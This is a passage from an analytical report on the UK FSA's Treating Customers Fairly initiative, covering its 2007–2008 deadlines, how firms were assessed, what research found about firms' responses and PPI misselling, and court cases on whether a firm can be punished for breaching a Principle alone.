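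The FSA enforced progress with deadlines. Insurance Post's *FSA sets deadline for firms falling behind with 'treating customers fairly'* reported the first, which was March 2007. By then firms had to be implementing TCF in a substantial part of their business, which meant having allocated resources and responsibilities, drawn up plans and processes, and created the capability to deliver it. In May 2007 the FSA added two more deadlines. By the end of March 2008 firms needed management information or other measures to test whether they were treating customers fairly. By the end of December 2008 they had to demonstrate that they consistently did so.

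As December approached, the FSA explained what it would look for. Senior managers should have created a culture in which staff understood fair treatment and the firm made relatively few errors, which it promptly found, corrected and learned from. The firm should be measuring every fairness issue that mattered to its business and acting on the results, and the measures should show fair outcomes. It should also have no serious failings, including in areas the FSA had previously publicised. This last condition gave firms a strong reason to read the FSA's publications, whatever their legal status.

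### How the FSA assessed 96 firms

To check progress against the March 2008 deadline, the FSA assessed 96 firms that had their own FSA relationship manager. They included most large retail groups and a sample of other firms with retail business. The FSA assessed small firms through a separate regional programme, mainly on how their managers behaved.

Most of the 96 first filled in a questionnaire about what they measured and how they reported it. FSA staff then read the reports that senior managers used, and interviewed the managers and the people who produced the figures. The staff could not review all of a large group, so they read its highest-level reports and tested the areas where they thought customers were at greatest risk. They often also listened to customers' calls or read a few files to check whether the firm's figures reflected the main problems.

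The FSA judged the measures on their adequacy, integrity and operational use. An adequate measure captures the outcome in question. For example, the number of leaflets the lender has sent out doesn't show whether buyers of job-loss cover can claim on it. A measure has integrity if it is accurate. The FSA had seen automated customer surveys in which staff could choose whom to put through and leave out anyone who seemed annoyed. To meet the test of operational use, the firm had to have the measure running, but did not yet need a track record of acting on it.

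A correct figure could also mislead the board. The FSA found firms whose overall figures for the quality of advice looked acceptable but concealed serious problems with particular products. Suppose the lender checks 1,000 sales and finds that 950 were suitable. The board sees 95% and takes no action. But if 60 of the buyers were over 65, and 45 of the 50 unsuitable sales were to them, the lender has sold the wrong product to three-quarters of its older customers.

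The firm's relationship manager carried out the assessment, with help from a central TCF team where necessary. Different managers might have applied different standards, so FSA staff with TCF expertise and representatives of the supervising division moderated every assessment. The FSA did not report how often assessors had agreed before moderation. Such a figure, like the one for the Australian nursing-home inspectors, would have shown how far supervisors already shared an understanding of "fairly".

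Only 13% of the 96 firms met the deadline. Among the rest, the FSA found some common failings in management. Senior managers gave the work too little support, and firms underestimated it and started late, or relied too heavily on figures they already produced. Firms also confused fairness with customer satisfaction, and processes with outcomes. To correct these last two mistakes, the FSA had to be more exact about what fairness meant.

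### Satisfied customers

Many firms offered their customer satisfaction scores as evidence of fair treatment. The FSA had already rejected this reasoning in its 2006 survey, because a customer may be satisfied with a product without realising that it is inappropriate for them. For example, a pensioner who buys job-loss cover may like the polite salesperson and quick paperwork. He may never discover the problem, because he has no job to lose and so may never make a claim. For the same reason, few complaints could not prove that a firm was fair.

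In 2008 the FSA explained what was wrong with the surveys. Many firms combined all the answers into a single score, including answers about things like whether the branch was clean. Some asked customers whether they were satisfied that the firm had properly explained all the risks, but customers can't tell whether an adviser has left one out. Firms also put effort into rewriting their literature and delivering it promptly without considering whether customers could understand it well enough to act on it.

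The FSA suggested asking customers "What does this product do?" and "Why did you buy it?" rather than "Do you understand the product?" A customer can answer the last question with a simple yes, but the first two require answers that the firm can compare with the facts. If a pensioner replies that the policy will pay his loan "if anything happens", the lender has evidence of a problem, even if he is happy with the policy. The FSA wanted firms to do more to ensure that the intended audience could understand the material, but it did not expect them to prove that customers had actually understood it.

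One could object that the FSA's position gives too little weight to customers' own judgement. The borrower with a safe job who pays £20 a month may know that he will probably never claim but value the peace of mind. If his satisfaction doesn't count, somebody else has to decide whether his reasons are good enough. Asking why he bought the policy partly answers this objection, because his answer would show that he knew what he was paying for and the pensioner's would not. Customers' opinions are also better evidence for Outcome 5, which depends partly on what the firm led them to expect.

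### Prompt answers

Firms' other mistake was to count what they had done for customers without checking whether it had worked. The FSA accepted that these process measures could help but also wanted evidence of outcomes.

| What firms counted | What the FSA also wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Complaints answered promptly | Whether the outcome for the customer was fair |
| Annual product reviews completed | What the reviews showed about results for consumers |
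| Staff who had completed fairness training | Whether they had understood it, for example by passing a test |
| Advertisements and leaflets reviewed | What proportion were unclear, why, and what the firm changed |

Complaints are the clearest case. Suppose one lender replies to every complaint about job-loss cover within a week, with a standard rejection letter. Another takes three weeks, but checks whether each customer could ever have claimed and refunds those who could not. The faster lender looks better if both report only their response times. It will probably look much worse if they also report how often the ombudsman upholds complaints they have rejected, a measure the FSA listed among its examples of good practice.

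Outcome measures have a drawback too, since they often arrive late. Years may pass before a borrower loses his job and finds out whether his policy pays out. The FSA criticised firms for relying heavily on claims and complaints as evidence that their communications were clear, because by then customers had already bought the product. Firms also needed to check beforehand, for instance by showing consumers a draft leaflet and asking what they thought it meant.

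The FSA did not require results until the December 2008 deadline, so its earlier deadlines are open to the same criticism as the firms' figures. A firm could have met the March 2007 deadline with plans and resources, and the March 2008 deadline with good measures, without showing that it had treated any customer more fairly.

### What could a firm rely on?

Principle 6 and the detailed rules were binding on firms, and the FSA reminded them in 2007 that some of its examples of poor practice breached the detailed rules. The six outcomes had a weaker status. According to Georgosouli, they were guidance that the regulator communicated informally, and they did not add to the legislation.

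The examples of good practice had even less legal force. The FSA said in 2008 that they were not "minimum standards" or guidance under the Financial Services and Markets Act. Ignoring an example did not in itself break the law, but a lender that copied one could not expect the protection that the FCA now gives firms that follow its general guidance. The disclaimer let the FSA publish examples quickly and change its mind later, while firms bore the risk of relying on them.

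In practice, firms could hardly treat any of this material as optional. Georgosouli concludes from past experience that the FSA's informal texts were no less authoritative than its Handbook. The test for the December 2008 deadline supports this view. To meet it, a firm had to have no serious failings in areas the FSA had publicised, so the FSA's earlier publications were relevant to whether the firm passed.

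Trade associations could write guidance too, and in November 2006 the FSA consulted on how to recognise it. Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval* describes three options. A "safe harbour" would require changes to the Handbook, a "sturdy breakwater" would bind only the FSA, and "implicit recognition" would have no legal effect. The FSA generally favoured the breakwater.

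The resulting scheme began in September 2007. In *Industry Guidance key role in Principles-Based Regulation* (2007), the FSA undertook not to act against a firm that had complied with confirmed guidance on the issue in question. Black explains that confirmed guidance was to be a "shield" for firms and not a "sword" for the FSA, which would not use the guidance against a firm that had chosen another method. Some in the industry were more worried that guidance would be used against firms than reassured by the protection it offered. Nick Prettejohn, chief executive of the insurer Prudential, warned that trade associations might fill the gaps in the rules with handbooks of their own. The FSA gave an assurance that it would not bring enforcement action based on such guides, according to Professional Adviser's *Industry guidance won't trigger action*.

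The "shield" gave firms only limited protection and, Black notes, was not a formal safe harbour. In its standard wording, the FSA promised only to take the guidance into account, and added that its view could not affect the rights of third parties. If the lender had followed confirmed guidance on job-loss cover, the FSA would presumably have taken no action against it, but the ombudsman could still have told it to compensate the pensioner. There was also little confirmed guidance at first. The first three documents dealt with outsourcing, investment research, and suitability and appropriateness under a European directive on investment markets. The FSA would not confirm other existing guidance retrospectively, so what trade associations had already written about TCF gave no such protection.

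### What firms still could not know

A critic in The Marketing Society's *'Treating Customers Fairly'* accused the FSA of refusing to give clear guidance and then punishing firms that interpreted its principles differently. The first charge is hard to reconcile with the amount of material the FSA published. A fairer complaint would be that firms could rely on so little of it. The FSA said it would act only against firms in clear breach of the Principles, but this gave firms limited reassurance because the FSA would be the first to decide which breaches were clear. Faulkner, in *The FSA and the government must tread carefully*, expected the uncertainty to make expensive compliance consultants even more necessary.

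Firms also had to guess how well they needed to perform. The FSA told them to set their own "stretching targets" and explain their choice. It accepted that even a fair firm would make a relatively small number of errors but never gave a figure, so a lender that found 2% of its sales unsuitable could not look up whether it had passed.

Georgosouli reports that firms were generally reluctant to use the discretion they had and preferred more detailed guidance. When they did use it, the regulator was often dissatisfied with the results. In 2007 the FSA introduced more detailed conduct rules for insurance, and the rules Georgosouli described in 2014 required firms selling PPI to establish whether the customer was eligible. A specific rule therefore covered the pensioner's case, which had once depended on the word "fairly".

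Treating Customers Fairly made one of the two harder cases from the start of the report clearer than the other. The FSA expected firms to consider whether PPI was suitable and which parts of a policy a customer could claim under, so the lender would have known to ask the borrower on a six-month contract about his work and to explain the limits of the cover. The borrower with the safe job is eligible and may understand the policy. His only grievance is that he pays £20 a month for something that hardly ever pays out, and none of the six outcomes mentions price.

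## Did Treating Customers Fairly work?

In May 2007 the FSA reported that 93% of major retail firms had met its first deadline, which tested whether they had plans. A year later, only 13% of the firms it assessed had met the second, which tested whether they could measure the results. The drop came from the change in test rather than from firms becoming less fair. The third deadline was meant to show whether firms treated their customers fairly, but the FSA cancelled its report on it.

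### Three deadlines

| Deadline | Firms | What a firm needed | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Major retail firms | Resources, plans and the capability to deliver TCF in a substantial part of the business | 93% |
| March 2007 | Medium-sized retail firms | The same | 87% |
| March 2007 | Wholesale firms to which TCF was relevant | The same | 74% |
| March 2007 | Small firms | The same | 41% |
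| March 2008 | 96 firms with their own FSA relationship manager | Adequate management information, or other measures, to test whether it treated customers fairly | 13% |
| December 2008 | All firms | Evidence that it consistently treated customers fairly | No published result |

By 2007 most large firms had at least started work on Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA reported that 80% of major retail firms and 50% of medium-sized ones believed they had done so when they assessed themselves in July 2006. Small firms were well behind. This fits the idea that firms learn what "fairly" means through contact with supervisors, though a firm with three employees may also have seen less point in drawing up a plan.

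Both the test and the group of firms had changed, so the fall from 93% to 13% does not show a decline. The FSA left small firms out of the 2008 results because it was still testing its method of assessing them.

Only about 12 of the 96 firms (13%) passed, and near misses counted as failures. One firm's managers used good figures to find and tackle problems, but the firm failed because it did not yet measure every relevant outcome. Staff at another firm could not say what they needed to measure. The FSA thought that about 80% of the 96 could still meet the December deadline with "a very substantial, continuing effort". That forecast left about 19 firms that the FSA doubted would meet it. By June 2008 the FSA had referred one firm for enforcement and ordered a skilled person review of another.

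Passing in 2008 did not show that a firm treated its customers fairly. Gilad (2010), in *Enlisting Commitment to Internal Compliance via Reframing and Delegation*, quotes the minutes of an industry forum held that July. Its members felt that some firms might have failed only because they couldn't prove they were treating customers fairly, and that others might have passed because their figures concealed unfair treatment. The forum had an interest in saying so, but the FSA's view was similar. In November 2007 it had found little evidence that managers' efforts were improving outcomes for consumers, and in June 2008 it said that even some firms that had passed still had much to do.

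The December 2008 deadline was supposed to show whether TCF had worked, but on 12 November the FSA announced in its *FSA statement on the Treating Customers Fairly initiative* (2008) that it would no longer publish a report on the results. Firms still had to meet the deadline, and supervisors would check their progress in routine assessments from January. Jon Pain, who ran the FSA's retail markets division, said that the change would deliver the benefits of TCF more quickly. Devlin, in *Measuring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness In Financial Services*, instead says that the FSA dropped a plan to sample 100 firms because the financial crisis had stretched its resources.

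Every firm in Gilad's research that was inspected after December 2008 reported that the FSA accepted it had "embedded" TCF. The contrast with the 13% figure may reflect a large improvement, but Gilad points out that it could equally reflect the FSA's change of priorities.

### What happened inside firms

Gilad's research is the most detailed independent account of how firms responded to TCF. *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) draws on 16 FSA speeches and on 50 interviews with 61 people, held between February 2008 and July 2010. Most of the interviewees worked for one of nine retail banks and building societies or one of 14 insurers, all with at least 1,000 employees. Most had also helped to run TCF at their firms, so they had reason to think well of it. Gilad did not try to measure whether customers did any better.

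For several years most firms did very little. Of the 22 firms for which Gilad had enough information, two had started a formal programme by 2005, four more started one in 2006, 15 waited until 2007 or 2008, and one never saw the need. Compliance departments had compared their firms' practices with the FSA's guidance, found few gaps and reported that all was well.

Managers generally believed that they already treated customers fairly. One chief executive could not see how else the firm could have grown from a back room into a large listed company. Others pointed to high satisfaction scores. Managers tended to see misselling as a problem of the 1980s and 1990s, something other firms did, or an invention of the press. Gilad (2011), in *Institutionalizing fairness in financial markets*, suggests that managers resist a duty emotionally when it threatens their idea of what sort of firm they work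 for, however much or little it costs to comply. Gilad thinks research on regulation has paid too little attention to such feelings.

The FSA may have made this belief easier to hold. In its speeches, it mentioned senior management 165 times but misselling only 17 times. Gilad thinks this was probably because misselling was such a sore subject. Tactful speeches about leadership and culture gave each firm little reason to think the FSA meant them.

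Managers eventually acted because the FSA put pressure on them. The share of its fining decisions that mentioned Principle 6 rose from zero in 2002 to 67% in 2007, according to Gilad. Some chief executives received letters in 2007 warning that their progress was unsatisfactory. At one bank, two critical reports by consultants had worried people but changed little, and senior managers took real notice only when the bank failed the March 2008 review.

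Compliance staff then had to turn this alarm into lasting commitment. They mostly avoided arguing about whether the firm had been unfair and asked colleagues to prove that it was fair, which was much harder to refuse. They also handed the work to other managers. In 14 of the 16 firms for which Gilad had detailed information, someone outside compliance coordinated TCF. This was often the head of "customer experience", a branch of marketing that uses surveys and other feedback to keep customers loyal.

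Individual business units often proposed their own measures and targets, which a central team then challenged. One interviewee said that if a unit proposed that 30% of its investment advice should be suitable, the team would reply that the FSA would generally expect 90%. The FSA had never given firms such a figure, but the team evidently believed it knew what figure the FSA expected. Black's interpretive paradox predicts this, since a general word had come to imply a number that only insiders had heard of. Gilad (2014) concludes in *Beyond Endogeneity* that the FSA and professionals inside firms constructed the meaning of the duty together.

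The table shows what the 16 firms said they had changed. The counts are approximate because Gilad asked open questions and sorted the answers afterwards.

| Area | Firms reporting a change | What they typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Management information | 16 | Rated mostly existing data red, amber or green against the six outcomes |
| Staff training | 16 | Set computer-based tests and handed out TCF mugs and mouse mats |
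| Clarity of information | 11 | Reviewed marketing documents and checked customers' understanding after the sale |
| Product design | 11 | Did more customer research; very few simplified their products |
| Pay | 9 | Tied bonuses partly to "quality"; none changed the structure of commission for independent distributors |
| Controls | 9 | Checked the quality of sales, claims handling and service |
| Customer feedback | 6 | Ran regular surveys and bought systems to record the answers |

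The spreadsheets support Black's suspicion that firms free to choose their own methods would end up with similar systems. The FSA had not prescribed the format and had, if anything, discouraged firms from relying too heavily on numbers. Gilad says the spreadsheets were similar because firms already used scorecards like these to manage risk. Firms typically set targets that matched what they were already achieving, with small improvements where they saw a commercial need.

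Some of the other changes brought back the confusion between satisfaction and fairness that the FSA had tried to correct. Several firms tied bonuses to customer satisfaction or to whether customers would recommend the firm. One manager said 80% of customers whose claims the firm had rejected felt fairly treated, and attributed this to clear and sympathetic explanations. But a sympathetic explanation does not make it fair to have sold a pensioner a policy he could never use.

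Most larger firms came to think the effort was worthwhile. Gilad reports that in a 2008 survey for the industry's Practitioner Panel, 55% of retail firms with an FSA relationship manager agreed that the benefits of TCF to their firm outweighed the costs. This was the most favourable view of any group, but it was only an impression, since the firms Gilad studied had not systematically compared costs and benefits. Managers at those firms mentioned benefits such as fewer complaints and a better understanding of why customers cancelled.

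Small firms seem to have found regulation in general more burdensome. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel reported that, in the same survey, 44% of very small firms strongly agreed that regulation was too great a burden, compared with 27% of firms with 20 or more full-time staff. Across all firms, 82% thought the burden too great, but 85% also saw a need for strong regulation, according to Cover's *Survey confirms FSA role*.

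Under TCF, firms still had to follow many detailed rules. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel fully supported TCF's aims but complained that day-to-day regulation was still unnecessarily detailed and prescriptive in some areas. Firms therefore paid to comply with both principles and detailed rules, and it is difficult to say which caused any improvement.

### Did customers notice a difference?

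The strongest evidence against TCF is the misselling of payment protection insurance. Many of the firms Gilad interviewed were selling this insurance while they compiled their spreadsheets on fairness, and widespread misselling continued until the competition authorities stepped in. Gilad concludes that TCF was unsuccessful at least in this respect. The failure is damaging because the FSA knew about the problem and had given firms specific suggestions for spotting it. TCF may have prevented other bad sales, but nobody has counted them.

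Complaint numbers are less informative. Firms reported an average of about three million a year between 2006 and 2009, but an average doesn't show whether customers were being treated better over time. More complaints could also be a sign of success if firms had made it easier to complain, as Outcome 6 required.

Customer surveys give a mildly favourable picture. Professional Adviser's *Majority of firms treat us fairly, say consumers* describes an FSA survey of 1,904 adults, of whom 63% were fairly or very confident that financial firms treated their customers fairly. Most (55%) saw no change in this over the previous 12 months, while 19% thought firms had improved and 11% thought they had got worse.

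Devlin later built a Fairness Index from a survey of 700 consumers, 100 for each of seven kinds of firm. The overall score was 72.4, which Devlin calls moderate. Brokers and advisers scored highest, at 83.6, while banks scored 68.1 and credit card companies 62.6. Devlin had no score from before TCF for comparison, so the index cannot show what the programme achieved. Opinion surveys also share the weakness the FSA found in satisfaction scores.

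The index is more useful as evidence of what customers consider fair. Devlin separated the fairness of a firm's procedures and manners from "distributive" fairness, which concerns price and how the firm and the customer share the benefits of the deal. Distributive fairness had roughly three times as much influence on customers' overall view as any other factor. The FSA had said in speeches that it did not want to regulate prices, so TCF covered distributive fairness the least, despite its importance to customers.

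### The financial crisis

The crisis that cut short the TCF reviews also discredited principles-based regulation as a whole. Critics said it had meant light-touch regulation, in which the FSA trusted firms to behave responsibly. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The criticism was largely justified for banks. Black recounts how Lord Turner, the FSA's new chairman, told MPs that regulators had put too much faith in markets to correct themselves. Supervisors had made sure that banks had proper systems and reporting lines, but left managers to decide whether a bank's strategy was sensible. Turner added that politicians had pressed the FSA to regulate even more lightly.

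Supervision under this approach could be minimal, as it was at Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007. The FSA was supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but its contact was remote and occasional, and the FSA as a whole assumed that far more monitoring was going on than there was.

Sants's remark does not explain this failure very well. Supervisors who rarely see a bank will miss its problems even if its managers are honest and its rulebook is detailed. The remark also does not fit the managers in Gilad's research, most of whom had principles and sincerely thought they were living up to them. The FSA got those managers to act by demanding evidence and threatening penalties, though it took about four years.

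Black replies to the critics that TCF was far from light. The FSA examined firms' products, pay and complaints, required data on all six outcomes and expected mystery shopping of their sales staff. This was much closer to the "intensive supervision" it adopted for large banks after the crisis than to its earlier supervision of them. The FSA had used TCF to illustrate what it meant by "principles-based". Black suggests that, if TCF was the model, the problem with bank supervision before the crisis was arguably that it was not principles-based enough.

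The difference between the two had a lot to do with politics. London competed with New York for wholesale business, meaning dealings between banks and other large institutions. That business could easily move abroad, and politicians did not want the FSA to drive it away. London faced no such competition in selling mortgages and home insurance to British households, and the victims of misselling could vote.

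Black's comparison shows that a regulator can apply principles intrusively, but not that intrusive supervision succeeds. The mis-selling of payment protection insurance gives reason to doubt that it does, and the government elected in 2010 criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail customers. But the financial crisis does not prove that detailed rules would have worked better. Regulators around the world used many different techniques, and Black notes that each technique failed at least once.

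The FSA kept its eleven Principles after the crisis and started calling itself "outcomes-focused". Its staffing changed more than its rulebook. Officials told Black that the FSA had spent roughly 60% of its resources on conduct and 40% on financial soundness, and that the crisis reversed these proportions. Treating Customers Fairly depended on supervisors to question firms and explain what fairness meant, so any emergency that needed their time could weaken it.

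### The case for a stronger duty

The FCA took over Principle 6 and the six outcomes in 2013. By 2021 it had decided they did not protect customers well enough, and it consulted twice that year on a new Consumer Duty. It said it still saw firms giving customers misleading or hard-to-understand information, selling unsuitable or poor-value products, and providing poor service afterwards. Some firms also took advantage of customers' inertia and predictable mistakes.

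The FSA would have recognised much of this twenty years earlier. The FCA responded by asking more of firms and spelling out its demands more fully, while still relying on broad duties and its own supervision. The clearest addition was that firms would have to make sure the price customers paid was reasonable in relation to the benefits they received. A lender could therefore no longer justify charging £20 a month to the borrower with a safe job merely by showing that he was eligible and had understood the leaflet.

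## Can a firm be punished, or made to pay, for breaching a principle alone?

By 2006 the FSA had abandoned its early assurance that it would rarely punish a firm for breaching a Principle alone. Black reports that cases based solely on Principles rose from 30% of the FSA's enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08.

In an April 1999 memorandum, the FSA told a parliamentary committee that it should be able to enforce a Principle against conduct that clearly violated it, whether or not the firm had broken a detailed rule. It also wanted to act against conduct that broke the spirit of a detailed rule but not the letter, and against repeated breaches that suggested a wider lack of care. Mr Justice Ouseley (2011) quotes the memorandum in *British Bankers Association, R (on the application of) v The Financial Services Authority*. His judgment is the fullest account by a court of how far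 the Principles bind, and is the main source for this section.

### What other firms can learn from a fine

The FSA's case against Citigroup in 2005 shows why a regulator might want to punish a firm that has broken no detailed rule. Five traders in the bank's London office built a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on many European markets at once. According to Black, they sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed, and several were disrupted for days. Nobody had foreseen the strategy, so no rule prohibited it. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up its profit of £9.96 million. It relied on Principle 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence, and Principle 3, which requires adequate risk management.

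Another bank could learn from this case to check how a new strategy might affect a market before using it. The case doesn't establish how large a trade is too large, because the two Principles concern care and controls and set no limit on trading.

Firms can learn more specific lessons from cases about the fair treatment of customers. In 2009 the FSA fined the mortgage lender GMAC-RFC £2.8 million for treating borrowers in arrears unfairly. The lender had imposed excessive charges and begun repossession proceedings before considering alternatives. Other lenders could compare their arrears fees with what the arrears cost them, and check how early they went to court.

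In 2013 the FCA fined Clydesdale Bank £8.9 million for how it treated borrowers after miscalculating the repayments on more than 42,000 mortgages. When the bank discovered the error, it expected borrowers who had paid too little to make up the shortfall through higher monthly payments. Borrowers normally have to pay what they owe, so a bank might have thought in good faith that this was fair. Other banks could learn from the fine that fairness also depends on who caused the debt to build up, but not how much of such a shortfall they should write off.

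Fines like these create little precedent, because most firms settle. GMAC-RFC and Clydesdale both received a 30% discount for settling early. Without it, GMAC-RFC would have paid £4 million, so contesting the case would have risked £1.2 million, legal costs and more bad publicity. A firm in that position has little reason to argue about the limits of a Principle. The regulator then publishes its own account of the breach, which shows other firms how it reads the Principle. But no independent judge has tested that reading, and it does not bind a tribunal in the next case.

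By 2010 the FSA had brought 24 enforcement cases over payment protection insurance (PPI), with fines totalling £12.6 million. The ombudsman had made tens of thousands of decisions about PPI sales in two years. Its barrister told the court that no firm in those cases had asked whether it could obey the detailed rules and still have to pay for breaching a Principle.

### Fox Hayes and the telephone call

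Firms also wanted to know how clearly the regulator must explain itself before it punishes them. The leading case concerned Fox Hayes, a firm of solicitors in Leeds. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an unauthorised company may promote investments to the public only if an authorised firm has approved the promotion. Fox Hayes was authorised, and between February 2003 and June 2004 it approved letters and research reports for overseas companies that wanted to sell shares to British investors.

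The Financial Services and Markets Tribunal's *Fox Hayes v The Financial Services Authority* (2007) describes how the scheme worked. An investor received a letter offering a free research report on a company whose shares he already owned. By asking for the report, he agreed that the overseas company could contact him about other investments. Salespeople then phoned to offer him shares in small companies quoted on an American market. He could not resell these shares for at least twelve months.

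Before the first letter went out, Malcolm Jones, the firm's compliance officer, listed the checks he planned to make. On 13 January 2003 he phoned the FSA and explained them. The Tribunal accepted his evidence that the FSA had reassured him he would be complying with the rules and doing "more than most".

The FSA later decided to fine the firm £150,000. It argued that Fox Hayes had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the promotions were "clear, fair and not misleading", and that the firm had reason to doubt the overseas companies' honesty. Both charges rested on detailed rules, though the rule behind the first was worded as broadly as any Principle. When the firm took the case to the Tribunal, the FSA added a charge under Principle 2.

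The Tribunal rejected most of the case. It found that Fox Hayes had taken reasonable steps, used someone with suitable expertise and met the standard of care in Principle 2. The firm's only breach was to continue after mid-November 2003, by which time it had reason to doubt its clients. According to InsureReinsure, the Tribunal also partly blamed the FSA for failing to give clear guidance and warnings about "boiler rooms", which pressure people into buying shares. The Tribunal reduced the fine to £146,000.

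In 2008 Black read the decision as an early sign that the Tribunal might demand considerable precision from the FSA about what firms should do, even where no detailed rule applied. That would have protected firms from much of their interpretive risk, because the FSA would have found it harder to punish a firm if it had been vague or had encouraged the firm over the telephone.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision in February 2009. It held that Fox Hayes had broken the FSA's rules by approving the material, and raised the penalty to £954,770, more than six times what the FSA had originally sought. The penalty included £454,770 for commissions that the firm's senior partner had personally received. The judges declined to rule on whether the FSA was also to blame.

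They therefore left open how precise a regulator must be. The case was a poor test of that question, because the harm was severe and few judges would want to reward a firm whose senior partner had profited from the sales. Law Gazette reports that Fox Hayes approved 34 promotions for five companies, which then illegally sold $21 million (£14.7 million) of shares to 670 investors. That is about £22,000 each, although the man who proposed the scheme had told the firm to expect a typical investment of about £2,000. A careful firm with no such commissions might still persuade a court that the FSA should have spoken more clearly, but it could not safely rely on a friendly telephone call.

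Litigation was also slow. The Court of Appeal sent some questions back, and the Upper Tribunal's *Fox Hayes v Financial Services Authority* (2010) records a further hearing in March 2010, almost six years after the last promotion. Firms that approved promotions in the meantime had to do so without knowing the outcome.

### Can a firm obey the rules and still breach a Principle?

In 2010 the banks brought a case that was a much clearer test of the Principles. By then the ombudsman was upholding most of the PPI complaints it received, and in the year to March 2009 it upheld 89%. Its chairman had written to the FSA in July 2008 that individual complaints were the wrong way to deal with a "systemic problem", since less confident customers might never complain.

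In August 2010 the FSA published a package of measures that listed common failings in PPI sales and linked each to the Principles or to other rules. If a firm assessing a complaint found a serious flaw in the sale, it was to assume that the customer would not have bought the policy without that flaw, unless the evidence showed otherwise. The FSA also told firms to look for the root causes of complaints and to consider compensating customers who had not complained.

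The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare the package unlawful. It first argued that because customers cannot sue for breach of a Principle, the FSA and the ombudsman could not require compensation for a breach either. The judge, Ouseley, rejected this. The Act only prevented customers from bringing court claims based on a Principle. The Principle was still a binding rule, and he thought the ombudsman would break the law by ignoring it.

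The second argument was harder to answer. The FSA had written detailed rules for selling insurance, some of which expressly restated or amplified the Principles. The banks said that a firm that followed these rules had met the Principles' requirements on the subjects they covered. Otherwise, they argued, the FSA could consult on a rule, weigh its costs and benefits, watch firms train their staff to follow it, and then demand something more.

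Refunds were the main example. Many customers paid for PPI with a single premium at the start, which the lender added to the loan. If they repaid the loan early, they often received less than a proportionate refund. If a customer paid £1,500 for five years' cover and repaid the loan after two, for example, a proportionate refund would be £900, but under the policy she might receive only £500. The detailed rules required a written summary of the policy, including its significant and unusual limitations, and required the salesperson to tell the customer that reading the summary was important. The FSA now said that in a face-to-face or telephone sale, fairness might also require the salesperson to point out the refund terms specifically.

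Ouseley agreed that this went further than the detailed rules, and held that it was lawful. He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". A firm must always comply with both the Principles and the rules. A detailed rule applies a Principle to one situation, but the Principle may require more, so following the rule does not prove that the firm has met the Principle.

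The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a detailed rule. In Ouseley's view, a contradiction would arise if the Principle required something the rule forbade, or forbade something the rule required. In the refund example, the rules said that the written summary could contain only certain listed information. The FSA's barrister accepted that using a Principle to add another topic could well create a conflict. Requiring the salesperson to mention the topic aloud did not create one, because the rules hardly dealt with what salespeople said.

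The banks also pointed out that Principle 7 requires communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, whereas the corresponding detailed rule required only "reasonable steps" to make them so. They argued that the FSA must have meant the narrower wording to limit the duty. Ouseley accepted the FSA's explanation that it had added "reasonable steps" because customers could sue under the detailed rule. He would have expected "the clearest possible language" if the FSA had meant to narrow the Principle. A regulator can therefore still give firms certainty on a point by stating that a rule is the whole of the duty.

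The FSA's best evidence was a case very like that of the pensioner with job-loss cover. One of its officials told the court that no specific insurance rule prohibited a firm from selling PPI to someone who could never claim, even if the seller knew it. She accepted that such a sale might breach other specific rules on particular facts. The banks replied that knowingly selling a useless policy would breach Principle 1, which requires integrity, and that their argument did not affect that Principle. Ouseley could not see why Principle 1 could fill the gap if Principle 6 could not. The banks' reply would also do little to help the pensioner whose lender never asked whether he had retired. That lender may have been careless without being dishonest, and Principle 6 fits its conduct much better.

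A third argument was about procedure. Section 404 of the Act allowed compulsory compensation schemes for widespread misselling, but at the time only with the approval of the Treasury and Parliament. Nemo, a lender that supported the banks, argued that the FSA had in effect set up such a scheme while avoiding these safeguards. Ouseley disagreed, because the FSA had issued guidance under which each firm examined its own failings. He thought it would be absurd for the regulator to have less power when a problem was more widespread. This part of the judgment is less convincing in practice, because the FSA had threatened "tough action" against firms that could not show fair outcomes, and few banks would have regarded the guidance as optional.

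The New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* reported in May 2011 that the banks had decided not to appeal. In *FSA welcomes the BBA and Nemo's decision*, the Financial Services Authority told them to get on with handling complaints, of which there had already been more than 1.5 million.

The FSA had estimated that the package would cost between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion over five years. Firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion, including later payments over undisclosed commission. Nobody could have deduced either figure from the word "fairly". Fines were a small part of what a Principle could cost firms, since the £12.6 million that the FSA had collected in PPI fines by 2010 was less than a thousandth of the compensation.

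### Did the FSA change the rules afterwards?

Firms had long complained that Principles let a regulator condemn conduct it had tolerated years earlier. In the 1990s, after the misselling of personal pensions, the FSA's predecessor made firms review their past sales. Black notes that the regulator relied on broadly worded requirements about suitability and knowing the customer, although it had taken no action while the sales were going on. Firms accused it of acting retrospectively, but it had enough political support to continue.

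The banks had some good evidence for a similar complaint about PPI. In 2006 the ombudsman service rejected a complaint about a policy without proportionate refunds, because both the agreement and the policy summary mentioned the term. In a later case, the firm's summary illustrated the effect of early repayment, as the industry and the FSA had agreed in 2006 that it should. The ombudsman still found against the firm, because it had not given the customer enough clear information. A bank that had designed its sales process around what the industry and the FSA agreed could reasonably feel that the standard had changed.

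Ouseley thought the FSA's measures had changed the emphasis but not the duty. The Principles had applied to insurance sales since 2005, and the FSA had always warned in its Handbook that the detailed rules did not cover everything the Principles required. The FSA wanted firms to do what it believed they should have been doing all along.

This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. The duty was in force at the time of the sales, and no bank could have thought it was allowed to give a misleading sales pitch. But a particular reading of an old duty can be new, and a firm can only act on the readings available when it makes the sale. The judge did not have to decide how much notice of a reading a firm should have, because the banks did not pursue an argument based on legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to foresee how the law will apply to them.

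Such an argument would probably have been hard to win. In *Winterflood Securities Ltd and others v Financial Services Authority* (2010), the Court of Appeal had recently held that the market abuse rules were compatible with legal certainty, even though a firm could break them without intending to abuse the market. That case concerned a statutory definition supported by a detailed code, so it does not settle whether a Principle alone is certain enough.

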